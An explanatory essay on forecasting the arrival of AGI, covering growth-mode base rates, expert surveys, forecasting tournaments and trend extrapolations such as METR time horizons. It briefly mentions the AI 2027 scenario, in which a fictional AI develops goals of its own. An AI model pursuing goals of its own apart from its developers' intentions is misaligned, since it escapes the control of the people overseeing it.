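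Hanson's original paper tries several versions of the calculation, which give dates from 1963 to 2162. The versions also differ in the number of modes. One needs an extra mode with a doubling time of 58 years, which Hanson finds difficult to interpret. When he refitted his preferred model using only data up to 1900, the doubling time for industry was almost the same as with the full data, but the date when industry became dominant moved from 2020 to about 2060. He concluded that estimates of timing seemed less reliable than estimates of growth rates.

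Two changes are very few to learn from, and the base rate depends on whether one counts them per doubling of the economy or per year. Two changes in 26 doublings is one in 13, which at 15 years per doubling means one change every 195 years, or about a 5% chance per decade. Two changes in two million years is about a 0.001% chance per decade, 5,000 times lower. Counting in doublings makes more sense if larger economies produce more discoveries, but two cases are not enough to test that.

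In the abstract of another version of the paper, Hanson says only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. A report on AI and economic growth from Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) describes a still more cautious argument. Growth has sped up greatly before, and we do not fully understand why, so we should give some probability to its happening again. This argument is reasonable, but it does not tell us when growth might speed up again.

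### Failed prophecies and the choice of class

Taking the outside view means forecasting from the record of similar cases, without considering the details of the new one. In a 2005 exchange, Yudkowsky told Hanson that there was no outside view of when AI will arrive, because no past situation was similar enough. Hanson (2005) replied in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts* that comparisons can be useful without such close similarity. He suggested looking at the occasions when someone predicted an event and called it unprecedented.

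Taw, a user of the forum LessWrong, later made a harsher comparison, putting belief in a singularity in the same class as other beliefs that a new world is coming. Taw said that these had never come true. Yudkowsky replied in *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* that people were using the outside view to cut off debate, and that this is justified only when the evidence is good enough to settle the question.

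Taw's reference class gives us a reason to put less trust in people who announce a new world, because many earlier believers were just as confident and were wrong. It is weaker evidence about AGI itself. If someone has wrongly predicted a stock market crash every year for twenty years, their next prediction is poor evidence that a crash is coming, but their mistakes don't make crashes any rarer. The class's perfect record of failure also depends on what it includes. It contains prophecies rather than transformations, so it leaves out farming and industry, which did create new worlds.

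Davidson considers a similar objection, that his method would give too much probability to the arrival of the Messiah or the discovery of the philosopher's stone. He replies that a forecaster would use different inputs for those, with a lower first-trial probability, an earlier start and a larger chance that the event is impossible. That avoids the absurd result, but it also shows that the forecaster has to judge how plausible a project is when choosing the inputs, because the formula does not distinguish plausible projects from hopeless ones.

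Past cases are the most reliable guide to a new one when it resembles them as closely as they resemble one another. For example, someone who has finished their Christmas shopping late five years in a row will probably finish late again. AGI partly resembles a research project, an economic revolution and a prophecy, so a forecast based on only one of these classes depends largely on which one the forecaster picks.

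### Giving weight to several classes

Forecasters can reduce this problem by averaging over several classes. Suppose a forecaster gives 50% of the weight to ambitious research projects, at 2.6% for the next ten years, 30% to Hanson's growth modes, at 5%, and 20% to failed prophecies, at zero. The average is 2.8%. A more sceptical forecaster might keep the growth modes at 30% but give the prophecies 50% and the research projects 20%, which lowers the average to 2.0%. Both averages treat AGI and a new growth mode as the same event, which they may not be. A forecaster who kept the other two classes in the same proportions would have to give the prophecies more than 90% of the weight to get an average below 0.3%.

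The weights should also change as failures accumulate, because those failures are less likely under an optimistic class. In one of Davidson's examples, a forecaster in 1956 gives equal weight to first-trial probabilities of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000. By 2020 the weight on 1/10 has fallen to about 7%, and the chance of AGI by 2036 is 5.4%, compared with 9.5% if the weights had stayed equal.

Averaging across reference classes makes the estimate less sensitive to any one of them, but someone still has to choose the classes and their weights. Davidson used no formula to combine his four comparisons. His reviewers suggested other comparisons, including ancient ambitions such as immortality and teleportation, and the long gap between Charles Babbage's designs for a computer and the first working machines.

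### Adding evidence

A prior is useful as a starting point. Suppose a forecaster begins with a 5% chance of AGI within ten years, or odds of 1 to 19, and then sees evidence that is ten times as likely if AGI is that close than if it is not. The odds become 10 to 19, a probability of about 34%. Starting from 1%, the same evidence gives about 9%. The result depends on both the prior and the evidence, and the hard part is deciding whether the evidence should multiply the odds by two, ten or a hundred.

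Davidson deliberately leaves out all evidence about what AI systems can do. He calculates that if AGI has not arrived by the end of 2025, his central estimate of the chance of AGI by 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%. AI systems improved enormously between 2021 and 2025, but he counts those years only as five more failures to develop AGI.

Evidence about the work remaining can also lower the estimate sharply. Using Laplace's rule, a forecaster in 2020 would have put the chance of AGI by 2036 at about 20%. If the forecaster had known that AGI still required three independent breakthroughs, and that researchers had sought each one since 1956, the chance would have been 20% × 20% × 20%, or 0.8%.

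These priors contain almost no information about the form AGI would take. Laplace's rule uses only the number of failures, so it gives the same probability whether AGI would come from machine learning or a simulated brain. Davidson's definition of AGI covers both a single program and a collection of narrower systems working together, and he admits that his judgements might not change if the definition were slightly easier or harder to meet.

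Hanson's growth modes do suggest a speed, but it depends on which earlier transition the next one resembles. In his model, farming replaced hunting abruptly, while industry replaced farming gradually. If the next transition were as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, he calculates that the economy would be doubling every year within three years of the first noticeable departure from normal growth, and might grow a millionfold in the two years after that. A transition like the start of farming would be even more sudden.

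## Expert surveys and forecasting tournaments

A base rate leaves out everything specific to AI, including how good current systems are. The people who build those systems know the most about this, so it is natural to ask them for a date. Their answers differ by decades and depend on how the question is worded and who answers it.

### Dates that people volunteered

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. That same year I. J. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. Marvin Minsky, who helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be substantially solved within a generation. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted Minsky as expecting a machine with the general intelligence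 of an average person in three to eight years, though he later denied saying it.

All of these dates passed without the event, but Simon's mistake was worse than Good's. Simon stated his prediction for 1985 as a certainty, while Good claimed only that the odds were better than even, and one miss at those odds is weak evidence about a forecaster's calibration.

Famous predictions are also a poor sample of what researchers believed. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee, 2019) mentions a poll that Donald Michie took at a London lecture series in 1972. Most of the people there expected human-level machine intelligence to take at least 50 years. People who expect AI soon have more reason to publish a date than people who expect it in a century, and journalists have more reason to report an early date.

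Armstrong and Sotala (2012), in *How We're Predicting AI*, studied 257 predictions about AI made since 1950, of which 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the midpoint when the predictor gave a range. "Between 2020 and 2100" and "exactly 2060" therefore count as the same prediction.

The dates were widely scattered, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. But 21 of the 62 predictions labelled expert (34%) expected AI in 16 to 25 years, as did 13 of the 33 labelled non-expert (39%). A popular explanation is that twenty years is soon enough to make a researcher's work seem important, but too far off for anyone to prove the researcher wrong soon. Armstrong and Sotala called the clustering weak evidence that experts prefer dates in this range. They also found that 15 predictions whose dates had passed had much the same spread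 as the rest, and concluded that experts added nothing to the accuracy of the dates.

That conclusion about experts rests on a mistake. In 2016 Katja Grace of AI Impacts reported, in a post called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, that the database did not record who was an expert. The column Armstrong and Sotala had used to identify experts recorded how each person arrived at the prediction, with "expert authority" as one possible entry. They agreed that this was an error.

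Other data suggest that different groups give different dates. In a survey by Toby Walsh, described by Gruetzemacher and colleagues, two groups of AI and robotics researchers gave median dates of 2065 and 2061 for human-level AI, while readers of an online article about a poker program gave 2039. In Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee's own survey, experts at a conference on human-level AI gave earlier dates, with less uncertainty, than experts at two general AI conferences.

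The comparison with failed predictions is also weaker than it looks. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so a prediction counted as failed if its date had passed. A prediction made in 1970 for 2050 could not have counted as failed, however badly its author had reasoned. The failed predictions were therefore bound to have fairly short horizons, and their resemblance to the others doesn't show that recent predictors were making the same mistakes.

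Armstrong and Sotala also tested the Maes-Garreau law, which Kevin Kelly of *Wired* magazine named in 2007 after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the writer Joel Garreau. According to the law, people predict that AI will arrive near the end of their own lives, in time to save them from death. Armstrong and Sotala could estimate the predictor's life expectancy for 55 predictions, and only 12 of the predicted dates (22%) fell within five years of the expected death. If the gaps between the two dates had been spread evenly over sixty years, about 18% would have fallen that close by chance, so the data give the law no real support.

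A looser version is only that people predict the event will happen within their own lifetimes. This is probably true of many predictors, but it is hard to infer anything from it, because a 40-year-old who predicts the event in twenty years expects to be alive then, whether or not a fear of death influenced the answer.

The paper's better argument for distrusting these dates comes from research on expert judgement in general. Experts tend to do well at tasks, such as weather forecasting, that they repeat often and where they quickly find out when they are wrong. Nobody has had that kind of feedback on a date for AGI. Armstrong and Sotala add that people are fairly good at predicting "grind", meaning work that takes known amounts of effort and money, but bad at predicting when someone will have a new idea. Many of the predictions in the database assumed that AI would arrive once computers matched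 some property of the brain. That assumption treats all the remaining work as grind, often without argument.

### Surveys of researchers

Survey organisers choose whom to ask, which removes much of the bias toward people who like to publish dates. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013 and received 170 responses. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of "high-level machine intelligence" by some time between 2040 and 2050, and a 90% chance by 2075. More than 40% of the responses came from people at AGI conferences, who gave the earliest dates.

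AI Impacts runs the best-known series of surveys, which it sends to everyone it can reach who has recently published at certain leading AI conferences. Some respondents forecast when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning that unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Others forecast when "full automation of labor" will be possible, meaning that for any occupation, someone could build machines to do it better and more cheaply than people. For each date below, the combined forecast gives a 50% chance that the milestone will be reached by then.

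| Round | Respondents | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | about 2061 | about 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

The gap is strange because an occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task better and more cheaply can also do every occupation. The date for occupations should therefore be no later than the date for tasks, yet in 2023 it was 69 years later. Each person answered only one version of the question, so no individual contradicted themselves. Perhaps "every task" is abstract, while a question about occupations makes people picture a particular job, such as a surgeon's, and think about everything it involves, but nobody has shown that this is the reason. People usually quote 2047, the date for tasks, but AI Impacts assigned the two versions at random, so no difference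 between the groups makes that answer more trustworthy.

The label also causes confusion. Müller and Bostrom used the same term, "high-level machine intelligence", for AI that matches or beats a typical person in most occupations, which is a much easier standard. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, reports the 2023 result under this easier definition.

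Between the 2022 and 2023 rounds, the date for tasks moved 13 years earlier and the date for occupations 48 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT between the two surveys, which probably explains much of the change. AI Impacts also recruited from twice as many conferences in 2023 and changed the order of some questions. But AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) found that forecasts for most of the 32 specific tasks included in both rounds had also moved earlier, so the shift wasn't confined to one badly worded question. A median date tends to drift later when the event doesn't happen, and only a real surprise brings it forward by more than a decade. If one year's news can move the date that far, researchers' earlier answers could have been accurate to within a decade only by luck.

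Researchers can also change their forecasts while the survey average stays about the same. For *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) surveyed researchers in 2019. Those they had not contacted before gave a date of 2060, almost the same as in 2016. The team also resurveyed some of the 2016 respondents, and that group's date had moved from 2062 to 2076.

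The organisers must process the answers before they can report any of these dates. Each respondent gives three points, such as a 10% chance by one year, 50% by another and 90% by a third. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's points and then averages the curves. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both steps require judgement.

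The averaging can matter a great deal. Suppose, as an extreme case, that half of all researchers are certain AGI will arrive within 20 years and the other half are certain it will take more than 100. The average curve reaches 50% after 20 years and stays there for another 80. One more response would put the median date either under 20 years away or over 100, depending on whether it came from an optimist or a pessimist. Real opinions are more spread out, but the median of a divided group can still be a date few of its members believe in.

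Critics often object to the response rate, which was 15% in 2023. Grace (2025), in *FAQ*, replies that this is normal or high for such a large survey of specialists, and that a similar survey by another team got 4%. The invitations didn't reveal the topic, so people could not easily choose to take part because they had strong views on AGI. AI Impacts paid respondents, and 95% of those who started the survey finished it. Researchers with more than 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to take part as the average person contacted.

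These are good answers to the worry that the respondents are unlike other AI researchers, but they don't address whether AI researchers in general are too optimistic about AI. They may be, because most people who expected the field to fail would have chosen another career. Respondents also had to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the 2047 date doesn't account for the chance of a serious war or collapse.

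The 2023 survey also asked what would happen after high-level machine intelligence arrived. The median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would become dramatically faster, for example tenfold, within two years of its arrival, and an 80% chance within thirty. The median chance that machines would be vastly better than humans at every profession was 10% within two years and 60% within thirty. When AI Impacts presented the argument for an intelligence explosion that takes less than five years, 29% of respondents thought it more likely right than wrong, and 47% thought the opposite.

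Some researchers now talk more readily about an intelligence explosion. In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), all but two participants were comfortable discussing one as though it would naturally follow once AI systems did AI research, but they disagreed widely about when it would happen and how fast it would be. The study is too small and selective to show that opinion has changed since 2023.

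### The spring 2026 panel

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies forecasting and runs tournaments, regularly questions a panel of AI experts, superforecasters (people with excellent records at predicting world events) and members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports answers from April and May 2026. The panel's definition of AGI is unusually precise. It requires a commercially available AI system that

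- can outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, judged by how people performed in 2025, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks in the job;
- costs no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. Assuming it did, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, and their median date was 2047.

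Accounting for the condition by multiplying by 80% gives an overall chance of about 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall median is therefore around 2057, seven years later than the headline date. These figures are approximate because the 80% and the dates are medians of separate answers and may come from different people.

The panelists predicted when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, not when AGI would arrive. Someone who expects it in 2045 but thinks colleagues will argue about it for three years should answer 2048. The institute chose this method because nobody else will announce an official result, but answers of this type are easy to misreport. In another question, panelists estimated what share of the panel would eventually say that AI progress had been "rapid", and the average expert said 23%. The institute first presented this as a 23% probability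 of rapid progress, but a forecaster could expect 23% of the panel to choose "rapid" while being nearly certain that progress would be slower. The institute corrected the wording after readers objected, according to a discussion under its *Introducing LEAP*.

The panel also rated AI's likely effect on society by 2040 on a scale devised by the statistician Nate Silver. Experts gave a 35% chance that the effect would be on the level of electricity, a 24% chance that it would be on the level of agriculture, and an 11% chance that it would be on the level of the rise of humans, which is the top level and probably the closest of these to a singularity. Among people who had answered the same question nine months earlier, the average rating rose more for superforecasters than for experts.

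### Forecasts with known outcomes

The psychologist Philip Tetlock has spent decades scoring forecasts of world events. His earlier work suggested that specialists could hardly beat well-informed generalists and that everyone's accuracy fell as they looked further ahead. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) complicate both findings in *Long-range subjective-probability forecasts of slow-motion variables in world politics*. They went back to forecasts that people made in 1988 and 1997 about the next 5, 10 and 25 years. The forecasts covered things that rarely change, such as which countries have nuclear weapons and where national borders lie.

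Specialists beat generalists at forecasting the spread of nuclear weapons. A follow-up, *Exploring the Limits on Meliorism*, explains that specialists could separate the countries that would get the bomb from those that would not as far as 25 years ahead. They had no such advantage in forecasting border changes.

This is some of the best evidence that long-range forecasting can work, but the nuclear specialists had an easier job than someone predicting when AGI will arrive. They were comparing many countries, and a country's reactors, scientists and enemies are visible years before it has a weapon. They could do well by giving higher probabilities to the right countries, even without knowing when each would succeed. AGI is a single event, and everyone agrees on which technology to watch, so forecasters have only the year left to predict.

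Tetlock also helped to run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 superforecasters and subject experts made forecasts between June and October 2022. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that four months of discussion hardly changed either group's views. Most of the questions were about long-term dangers to humanity, but 38 of the 172 had answers by mid-2025. The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that experts and superforecasters did about equally well on these overall.

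On AI, both groups expected too little. The table gives the probability that each group assigned to what AI systems actually achieved.

| Result by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions in 57 subjects | 25.0% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
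| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The median superforecaster had expected the Olympiad result in 2035 and the median expert in 2030. It came in July 2025.

On each of the four questions, experts gave the true outcome two to four times as much probability as superforecasters did. If the questions were independent tests, those ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1 in the experts' favour. But all four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models, so a person who underestimated that improvement would have missed on every question. If the four questions amount to a single test, the ratio is only about 3 to 1. The right ratio is between these two figures, and probably nearer the lower one.

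Later forecasts show the same pattern. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared 18 months of AI progress with forecasts by several groups and by Todd himself, who writes about AI and sits on the institute's panel.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | Todd: 32% by end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% by end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
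| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | Todd: 23% by end of 2026 | 53% by end of 2025 |
| Longest software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, in skilled-human time | Most forecasters: 3 hours by end of 2026 | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI help | Most forecasters: 4% by end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

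Todd's two test-score forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low. Superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and AI experts did somewhat better. Leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate it, though only slightly. Todd suggests that anyone who read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done well. *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of very fast progress, also predicted slightly faster progress than occurred. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that real progress was about 65% of the pace they had described, and later raised that to about 75%.

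The biggest surprise was in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts ran a newer round of its survey with more than 1,000 researchers. Todd reports that their median date for AI to solve a long-standing open problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem, was about 2054. By October 2026 AI had solved hundreds of important open problems, apparently including a Millennium Prize Problem that September. The experts in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) came closer, giving a median 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. Todd had put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7%.

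Todd's comparison is informal. He chose which forecasts to include, and company leaders' remarks in interviews are harder to score than a panelist's numbers. Leaders also know about their laboratories' unreleased work and can spend money to make their own predictions come true. This helps them forecast next year's products but may not help them forecast the 2040s. Still, Todd's main finding matches that of the 2022 tournament, which other people designed and scored.

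Early AI researchers such as Simon and Minsky expected human-level AI decades too soon, while recent forecasters have expected test scores to rise too slowly. A person can make both mistakes, by underestimating how fast scores will rise and how much human-level AI requires beyond high scores. Forecasters in Todd's comparison underestimated what AI would be able to do by now, but they were mostly right that it would have little effect on total output and employment.

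### Disagreement at the end of 2026

Well-informed people who have seen the same surprises still give very different dates. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel used to think superintelligence was most of a decade away or more. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, published on 13 November 2026, he wrote that he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030, largely because of how fast it advanced in mathematics.

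Two weeks later, in a debate that Patel published, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would, before 2029, produce AI better than any human expert. His median date for full automation was 2040. At the early end, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect AI that can replace a company's human AI researchers in 2027, unless people deliberately slow it down.

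Patel's 2030 and Erdil's 2040 differ partly because the two forecasts use different milestones. AI that is better than every expert at intellectual work could exist for years before it had automated a building site, so the forecasts are closer than they look. But Patel and Erdil also disagree about how well progress in mathematics predicts progress in other fields. A computer can check a mathematical proof, which makes it easy to train an AI system by rewarding it for correct answers. Much other work gives no such clear signal. If progress there depends on having one, mathematics will turn out to have been an unusually easy case. Patel's date becomes much more plausible if AI systems can apply what they learn from mathematics to other fields.

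### From next year's scores to a distant date

Suppose someone measures AI ability in points, and three forecasters use the same measure.

| Forecaster | Expected gain per year | Points still needed for AGI | Years until AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 100 | 10 |
| B | 10 | 300 | 30 |
| C | 5 | 100 | 20 |

If AI gains 10 points next year, a tournament will show that C expected progress to be too slow, and C should bring the date forward from 20 years to about 10. The tournament can't show whether A or B is right, because they will make the same predictions every year until A's date arrives. Their dates are 20 years apart because they disagree about how far there is to go, and short-range questions don't test that.

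The tournament results therefore give people who expected slow progress a good reason to move their dates earlier, but a much weaker reason to adopt the dates of whoever scored best. Someone in A's or B's position could rank first on every set of short-range forecasts and still be wrong about AGI by decades.

The results are more useful when a forecaster's long-range view implies unusual predictions about the near future. Someone who thinks language models will never be able to do original mathematics has to predict that they won't solve famous open problems. When a model solves one, the solution is evidence against that person's reasons for expecting AGI late, as well as against the forecast itself. This is roughly what happened to Patel. Forecasters who want others to check their long-range views should therefore say which near-term results would surprise them.

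Superforecasters underestimated recent AI progress more than experts did, yet on the spring 2026 panel their median date for AGI was three years earlier than the experts'. They also expected AI to handle eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, while experts said 2030. The superforecasters may have learned from their mistakes or overcorrected. Their earlier accuracy scores can't show which, because those scores measure forecasts based on views they have since changed.

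A direct test of long-range forecasting skill would require many forecasts of distant events, and Open Philanthropy has pointed out that each such study takes at least ten years to produce results. Some parts of the AGI forecasts can be checked sooner. For example, the forecast from the 2023 survey included a 10% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2027. If they don't, the result will do little to show whether a median of 2040 or 2100 is right, because people with either median would have expected it.

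## Models that date advanced AI from measured trends

Some forecasters calculate a date for advanced AI instead of asking people for one. They choose a measure that has been growing steadily, decide what value would mean that the event has happened, and work out when the trend will reach it. If the measure doubles at a constant rate, then

time remaining = doubling time × log₂(threshold ÷ present value)

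The logarithm turns the remaining growth into a number of doublings. A measure that still has to grow 32-fold, for example, needs five.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) includes a rough forecast of AGI based on revenue. The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group whose members include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and Eli Lifland. At the end of 2025 the leading AI companies were taking in about $20 billion a year, and their revenue was growing 4.1-fold annually. At that rate, it would grow 5,000-fold in six years, reaching $100 trillion, or most of the world's present output, at the end of 2031. The group gives this method some weight, but notes that every earlier fast-growing technology sector levelled off and that nobody knows what level of revenue would correspond to AGI.

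If the true threshold is twice the estimate, the predicted date moves later by one doubling time, but if the true doubling time is twice the estimate, the whole wait doubles.

### Computing power and the brain

The oldest models of this kind measure computing power and base their threshold for AGI on the human brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then revised the date to 2040 in 1999. Around 2000, Kurzweil and future DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s. The AI Futures Project thinks this method has a surprisingly good record. That seems generous, since Moravec's first date passed without AGI and the other dates have not come yet.

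Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg asked how much computing power it takes to *run* a brain, but in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra asked how much computation it takes to *train* one. Her lowest threshold was the computation a brain performs while a person grows up. A brain performing 10¹⁵ operations a second for about 30 years, or 10⁹ seconds, performs 10²⁴ operations. Her highest threshold was the computation performed by all the nervous systems in our evolutionary past, about 10⁴¹ operations. If the amount of computation a company could afford doubled every year, it would reach the highest threshold 56 years after the lowest.

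Cotra spread her probability over these and several thresholds in between, most of them based on how neural networks learn. She then projected cheaper chips, better algorithms and bigger budgets. Her median date for transformative AI, meaning AI with an impact like the Industrial Revolution's, was 2052.

In 2023 Tom Davidson, who had earlier worked on semi-informative priors, published a model with a similar threshold and an added feedback loop. The model divides AI research into many tasks, and research speeds up as AI takes over more of them. One input is the increase in effective compute (computing power multiplied by gains in algorithmic efficiency) needed to go from automating 20% of tasks to automating all of them. His median date for AGI was 2043, and a single run with his preferred settings gives 2040.

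Both forecasts now look late. GPT-4 was not transformative, although OpenAI trained it with about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, 20 times Cotra's lowest threshold, but she had given that threshold little weight. The growth rates were a larger problem, because computing power and algorithms both improved faster than Cotra and Davidson expected. By 2022 Cotra had moved her median to about 2040. The AI Futures Project found that Davidson's model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s once its inputs are updated. That is about a decade earlier, with no change to his account of how AI speeds up research.

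### Extending METR's time horizon

A threshold based on the brain depends on a loose comparison between neurons and chips. Since 2025, many forecasters have preferred to measure what AI systems can do. The measure they use most comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to do tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It gives the same tasks to an AI model and fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time. The model's 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives a 50% chance of success. The time horizon measures how difficult the tasks are, and the AI usually finishes them several times faster than a person would.

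In March 2025 the longest model horizon was about an hour, and METR reported that horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimated in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best public models had horizons of up to 27 hours and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

Suppose the threshold is a task that would take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours. The horizon would have to grow 74-fold, which takes 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, it would reach the threshold 22 months after November 2026, in autumn 2028. The table gives the dates for other thresholds and for the older doubling time.

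| Threshold | Doublings needed | Wait if doubling takes 3.6 months | Wait if doubling takes 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| One working month (167 hours) | 2.6 | 9 months | 18 months |
| One working year (2,000 hours) | 6.2 | 22 months | 43 months |
| Ten working years (20,000 hours) | 9.5 | 34 months | 67 months |
| A 40-year career (80,000 hours) | 11.5 | 42 months | 81 months |

Raising the threshold from one year to ten adds only a year at the faster rate. Returning to the slower rate nearly doubles every wait, so the forecast dates depend heavily on whether the recent speed lasts. Early in 2026 the analysis *METR Time Horizons* calculated that horizons were growing tenfold a year, or doubling every 3.6 months. It expected growth to slow in 2026 or 2027, because companies could not keep rapidly increasing their spending on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good results)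 indefinitely. METR's November figures show no slowdown so far.

Errors in the horizons themselves matter less. The human times are uncertain because METR often has only a few attempts at a task and averages the successful ones. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for this could move every horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but changed the doubling time by less than 10%. A factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, or about four months. A bias that the analysis could not test might be more serious. If METR gave the longest tasks to its best people, the times understate how hard those tasks are, and the doubling time could be wrong too.

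The same proportional increase in human time may also not always make tasks equally harder for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed the results of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Some of the past growth in time horizons may therefore reflect a range in which difficulty rose slowly. Nobody knows whether difficulty rises unusually slowly or unusually quickly between 27 and 2,000 hours.

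### No known threshold

A working year is a convenient threshold, but there is no evidence that anything in particular happens when AI reaches it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* observes that people who share METR's chart often imply that AI will soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR itself gives three reasons why even an 8-hour horizon would not mean that AI can automate all jobs:

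- The human times are for someone new to the project, such as a freelance contractor. An experienced employee gets much more done in eight hours.
- The tasks come from a few technical fields. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable work.
- The tasks have clear instructions and a computer can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that are hard to score.

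The second reason could delay full automation by years. If AI's horizon in some necessary kind of work is a thousand times shorter than in software, it is ten doublings behind, which is three years at the faster rate. That calculation assumes that horizons grow equally fast everywhere. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) found similar exponential trends, at different levels, in other fields, including self-driving and the use of ordinary computer programs. But Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, points out that the measures on which progress has recently sped up are concentrated in programming and mathematics, where computers can easily check answers. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models in METR's November tests also had to design new evaluations of AI, and that METR's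 staff judged none of the designs useful.

*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons projected from METR's trend with figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, the projected horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. A gap of that size would mean a lag of only about 18 months if real work followed the same trend. Naam argues that it does not, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly than the projections between June and October. Four months is a short period, and some tasks that employees give an AI may be impossible for anyone. But these figures describe the kind of work the forecasts are about, so they are a good reason to distrust the 22-month answer.

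The AI Futures Project has run into the same problem. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write that it is unclear which time horizon would mean that AI can take over a company's coding, or whether any finite horizon would. Earlier that year, Kokotajlo had cut his threshold, measured at 80% success, from three years to one because a new model, Claude Opus 4.6, impressed him. At his estimated doubling time of four months, that judgement alone moved his forecast date about six months earlier.

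### *AI 2027* and growth that keeps accelerating

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known of these forecasts, is a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over its coding and then its research during 2027, with superintelligence following by the end of the year. The forecasters chose 2027 because they judged it the single most likely year, but their median dates were later. In April 2025, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. Many readers nevertheless took the story as a confident prediction for 2027.

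The most likely year comes before the median whenever a forecast has a long tail of late dates. For example, a forecaster might give AGI an 8% chance of arriving in 2026, 15% in 2027, 12% in 2028, 9% in 2029 and 7% in 2030. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2030, when the total first passes 50%. The details of the AI 2027 story were even less likely. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland recalled giving perhaps 10 or 20% to the particular goals that the fictional AI develops.

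The group also published a model to support the scenario. It dated the arrival of a "superhuman coder", an AI that programs as well as a company's best engineer but much faster and more cheaply. One version extended METR's time horizon, and in some of its simulations each doubling took 10% less time than the one before. That small change has a large effect, as METR's November 2026 figures show when we start from 27 hours and a first doubling of 3.6 months:

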